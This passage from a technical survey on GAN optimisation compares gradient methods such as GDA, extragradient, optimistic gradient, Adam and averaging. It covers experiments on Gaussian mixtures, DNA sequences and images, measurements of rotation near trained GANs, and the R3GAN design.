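Zhang and Yu tested a game much closer to the theory, the Gaussian-mean GAN with a sigmoid on the discriminator's output. Near its solution this game is bilinear, with every singular value equal to 1/4, the slope of the sigmoid at zero. Under alternating updates, stochastic GDA went round a cycle and extragradient converged, as predicted. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, diverged. (Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, and usually adds positive momentum.)

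Zhang and Yu also found settings in which alternating updates converged and simultaneous ones did not. One was an optimistic method with a coefficient of 0.2 on the current gradient and, for one player only, 0.1 on the previous gradient. This outcome agrees with their exact conditions, under which the simultaneous version fails for every singular value, though by less than 0.1% here, and the alternating version converges. Another was negative momentum with a coefficient of −0.1, which never converges on a bilinear game under simultaneous updates.

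The last test trained networks with three hidden layers of 256 units on a mixture of normal distributions, using the original GAN loss. Alternating updates again converged faster than simultaneous ones, for both GDA and the optimistic gradient. But simultaneous GDA also converged, which it can't do on a bilinear game. This is probably because the spread of the data produces damping under the original loss.

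The step size probably matters as well. If the game has eigenvalues −δ ± iω, simultaneous GDA converges when

η < 2δ/(δ² + ω²).

Zhang and Yu used a step size of 0.01. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with step sizes between 0.01 and 0.1, in which small networks were trained on a mixture of two normal distributions with exact gradients over all 10,000 data points. Gradient descent was unstable in these experiments, while extragradient brought the gradient norm down to a low level. The two results are compatible if the game has some damping, but not enough to stabilize gradient descent at the larger step sizes.

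Peng and colleagues trained GANs on a mixture of eight Gaussians with five methods: simultaneous RMSProp, alternating RMSProp, consensus optimisation, the symplectic adjustment of Balduzzi and colleagues, and RMSProp with their own alternating centripetal correction. RMSProp rescales steps as Adam does, but without momentum. They compared pictures of the generated points after 1,000 to 8,000 iterations and described their own method as competitive with the others. Each of its iterations took slightly longer than one of plain RMSProp, but far less time than one of consensus optimisation or the symplectic adjustment, which both differentiate through gradients.

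They also combined the optimistic gradient with RMSProp and tried 20 step sizes from 0.00002 to 50, but none recovered the mixture, even after 20,000 iterations. The centripetal method has almost the same formula, but Peng and colleagues gave the gradient difference a coefficient 1,000 times the learning rate and alternated the updates. Either change could explain the different result. Zhang and Yu's optimistic gradient did learn a mixture, without RMSProp. Success on this kind of task is therefore hard to predict from a method's name without also knowing the coefficients, the update order and the rescaling.

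### DNA sequences and images

In the most careful of the early comparisons, Daskalakis and colleagues sampled 40,000 DNA sequences of six nucleotides from a known distribution and trained Wasserstein GANs on them with convolutional networks. They trained 50 models for each optimiser and learning rate, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true distributions.

The comparison used two rules for choosing models. The first picked the learning rate and iteration with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data. The second picked the model after the last epoch. The table ranks the 13 methods by median divergence, where 1 is the best rank, and uses each method's best learning rate for the second rule.

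| Method | Discriminator updates per generator update | Rank, held-out loss | Rank, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient, three variants | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Optimistic gradient, three variants | 5 | 5, 7, 10 | 7, 9, 10 |
| Optimistic Adam | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Adagrad | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Adam | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Plain gradient steps | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Nesterov momentum | 5 | 12 | 11 |
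| Momentum | 5 | 13 | 12 |

The optimistic gradient with one discriminator update per generator update did well under both rules. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this, since a discriminator that updates five times between generator updates is harder to predict. However, they ran none of the non-optimistic methods with one discriminator update. With five updates, where they ran both optimistic and non-optimistic methods, the optimistic gradient had no clear advantage. Adagrad beat all three optimistic variants under the first rule, and Adam beat them under the second. Both momentum methods, which used a coefficient of 0.9, ranked poorly, which fits the bilinear prediction.

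The learning rate mattered at least as much as the method. Of all 39 combinations of method and learning rate, Optimistic Adam with one discriminator update was the best at the last epoch with a learning rate of 0.005 and the worst with 0.05.

Daskalakis and colleagues also tested Optimistic Adam, which takes twice the current Adam step minus the previous one, on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured image quality with the inception score, which uses an image classifier to reward recognisable and varied pictures. This time they included ordinary Adam with one discriminator update, and it performed poorly. Optimistic Adam with one update scored higher than Adam with five, and they repeated this comparison over 35 runs of 30 epochs. All methods used a learning rate that earlier work had chosen for Adam, so the settings didn't favour the new method. This is the best evidence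 that a method from the bilinear theory can improve an image GAN, although it comes from one architecture and one data set.

The evidence for extragradient on images is weaker. Gidel and colleagues combined it with Adam and called the result ExtraAdam. Berard and colleagues trained GANs with ExtraAdam and with Adam on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. ExtraAdam had slightly better inception scores, and Adam sometimes ended at unstable points. On MNIST both optimisers ran for the same number of iterations, although an extragradient iteration normally computes the gradient twice. The momentum coefficient was also different, 0.9 for ExtraAdam and 0.5 for Adam. Qi and colleagues report that their adaptive version of the centripetal correction beat several baselines on four image data sets.

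Small gains like these are hard to interpret because tuning and chance have effects of a similar size. Liang and Stokes cite a large 2017 comparison of GANs by Lucic and colleagues, in which most improvements from algorithmic changes disappeared once hyperparameter tuning and random initialisation were taken into account. Because of that finding, they used 16 seeds and measured error numerically instead of relying on selected pictures.

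### Rotation and curvature near trained GANs

If the ranking of methods on bilinear games doesn't carry over to GANs, the bilinear model might not describe trained networks. Berard and colleagues tested this by measuring the gradient field near the end of training. They trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty and with the non-saturating loss. In the non-saturating loss, the generator minimises −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). This gives the generator stronger gradients when the discriminator easily recognises its samples, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

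They first measured the gradient field along the straight line from the initial parameters to the trained ones, and slightly beyond. At each point, they computed the cosine of the angle between the field and the line. If the field only attracted, the cosine would jump from 1 to −1 at the solution. If it only rotated, the cosine would be near zero except for a bump close to the end of training, because the trained parameters slightly miss the exact solution. The bump appeared for every loss and data set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the cosine also changed sign there, so the field both rotates and attracts.

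The second measurement was the eigenvalues of the field's Jacobian at the trained parameters. Many had large imaginary parts, as in a bilinear game. They lay close to the imaginary axis with the non-saturating loss and spread further to the stable side with the penalised Wasserstein loss. Image GANs therefore show both rotation and damping, but the bilinear model leaves out damping.

Berard and colleagues also examined the curvature of each player's own loss. In every case the generator was at a saddle point of its loss, so it could have improved if the discriminator had been held fixed. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point of its loss too. The generators still produced good images.

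A small example from the same work shows how such a point can be stable. The generator has two parameters, and at the solution its loss curves upwards in one and downwards in the other. If the generator moves along the downward direction, the discriminator's response rotates the loss surface until that direction slopes upwards. All three eigenvalues of the joint system are stable, so plain gradient descent with small steps converges to the solution. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays at the centre if the saddle turns fast enough.

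This weakens the earlier objection to methods that converge to points where a player could do better by moving alone, because such points can still give good generators even if they are poor solutions of the game. It also weakens the case for judging a GAN optimiser by its distance to a saddle point.

The measurements don't determine κ. Finding all the eigenvalues of a large network takes too much computation, so Berard and colleagues computed only those of largest magnitude. The step counts on the running example depend mainly on the smallest singular value. Without it, nobody can tell whether a method of order κ would reduce the number of steps for a GAN by a factor of ten or a million. The measurements could also miss a small eigenvalue on the unstable side.

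### Averaged generator weights

GAN practitioners often don't use the last iterate at all. They generate images with an exponential moving average of the generator's weights,

m_t = (1 − 1/W)m_{t−1} + x_t/W,

where W is roughly the number of recent steps that count. Berard and colleagues list averaging, along with extragradient, optimism and gradient penalties, among the methods suited to strong rotation.

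The earlier objection to averaging network weights is weaker for a moving average, which covers mostly nearby points. In the two-weight example, averaging (1.01, 1/1.01) with (1, 1) gives a network that multiplies its input by 1.000025 instead of 1. The error is proportional to the square of the distance between the points, so it is small if the weights move little within the window.

On a bilinear game, the benefit is easy to calculate. Under alternating GDA with s = ησ, the moving average goes round the same ellipse as the iterates, but smaller by a factor of about

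√(1 + s²W²).

In the running example with η = 0.1 and W = 1,000, the moving average shrinks the orbit 100-fold in the strong direction and 10-fold in the weak one. The average of a cycling GAN can therefore look much better than the last iterate, but it doesn't converge, because the factor by which it shrinks the orbit stays constant over time. Averaging also helps least in the directions that rotate most slowly.

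Last-iterate guarantees still matter when a moving average of the weights is used, though the average complicates the case for them. The training path doesn't depend on the average, since the gradients are computed at the current weights. If that path spirals outwards, the average eventually does too. If the last iterate converges linearly, and its error shrinks more slowly than the weight the average gives to old steps, the average converges at the same linear rate. Lookahead does change the path, because it continues training from the averaged point.

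### What current GANs use

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3GAN, an attempt to reduce GAN training to its essential parts. It starts from StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, removes its special features, and rebuilds it with a new loss and a modern convolutional architecture. The loss pairs each real sample with a generated one and depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two. It also penalizes the discriminator's slope on real data (R1) and on generated data (R2).

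Huang and colleagues use Adam with its momentum coefficient set to zero. They considered negative momentum, citing Gidel and colleagues, but rejected it because the best coefficient would be one more setting to tune. They found that momentum, too high a learning rate or normalisation layers often made training fail. They kept StyleGAN2's settings for the moving average of weights while developing the model. They don't use extragradient, the optimistic gradient or consensus optimisation.

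This optimiser wouldn't converge on a bilinear game. If the gradients change slowly compared with Adam's averaging window, each player moves by about η per step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. On the game xy, the parameters then go round a diamond on which |x| + |y| is constant. The penalties in the loss therefore have to provide the stability. The bilinear model has influenced current practice mainly through these penalties, which come from the analysis of small games like the Dirac-GAN and change the game instead of the algorithm.

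Huang and colleagues prove local convergence with either penalty alone, but their experiments show that a local theorem can guarantee little. They trained small networks on Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three digits, giving 1,000 equally common classes.

| Loss | Penalties | Classes generated | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
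| Paired | R1 | training diverged | – |
| Original | R1 | training diverged | – |

Training with the paired loss still failed when the weight of R1 was varied from 0.1 to 100. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples, where R1 has no direct effect. Early in training those samples are far from the real data, so the theorem's assumption that training starts near the solution doesn't hold. Applying the penalties only once every eight minibatches, a common way to save computation, also made training fail completely on Stacked MNIST and several two-dimensional data sets, but it made results on photographs only slightly worse.

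On FFHQ, a data set of face photographs, Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each change by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better generators. In short training runs, the stripped-down StyleGAN2 scored 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and the new architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Most of this gain came from the architecture, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the architectural changes possible. With full training and tuning, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They report no error bars because single runs took days or weeks.

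*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate time-lapse images of embryos from limited data. It cites the oscillation and divergence of ordinary GAN training as one reason for choosing R3GAN.
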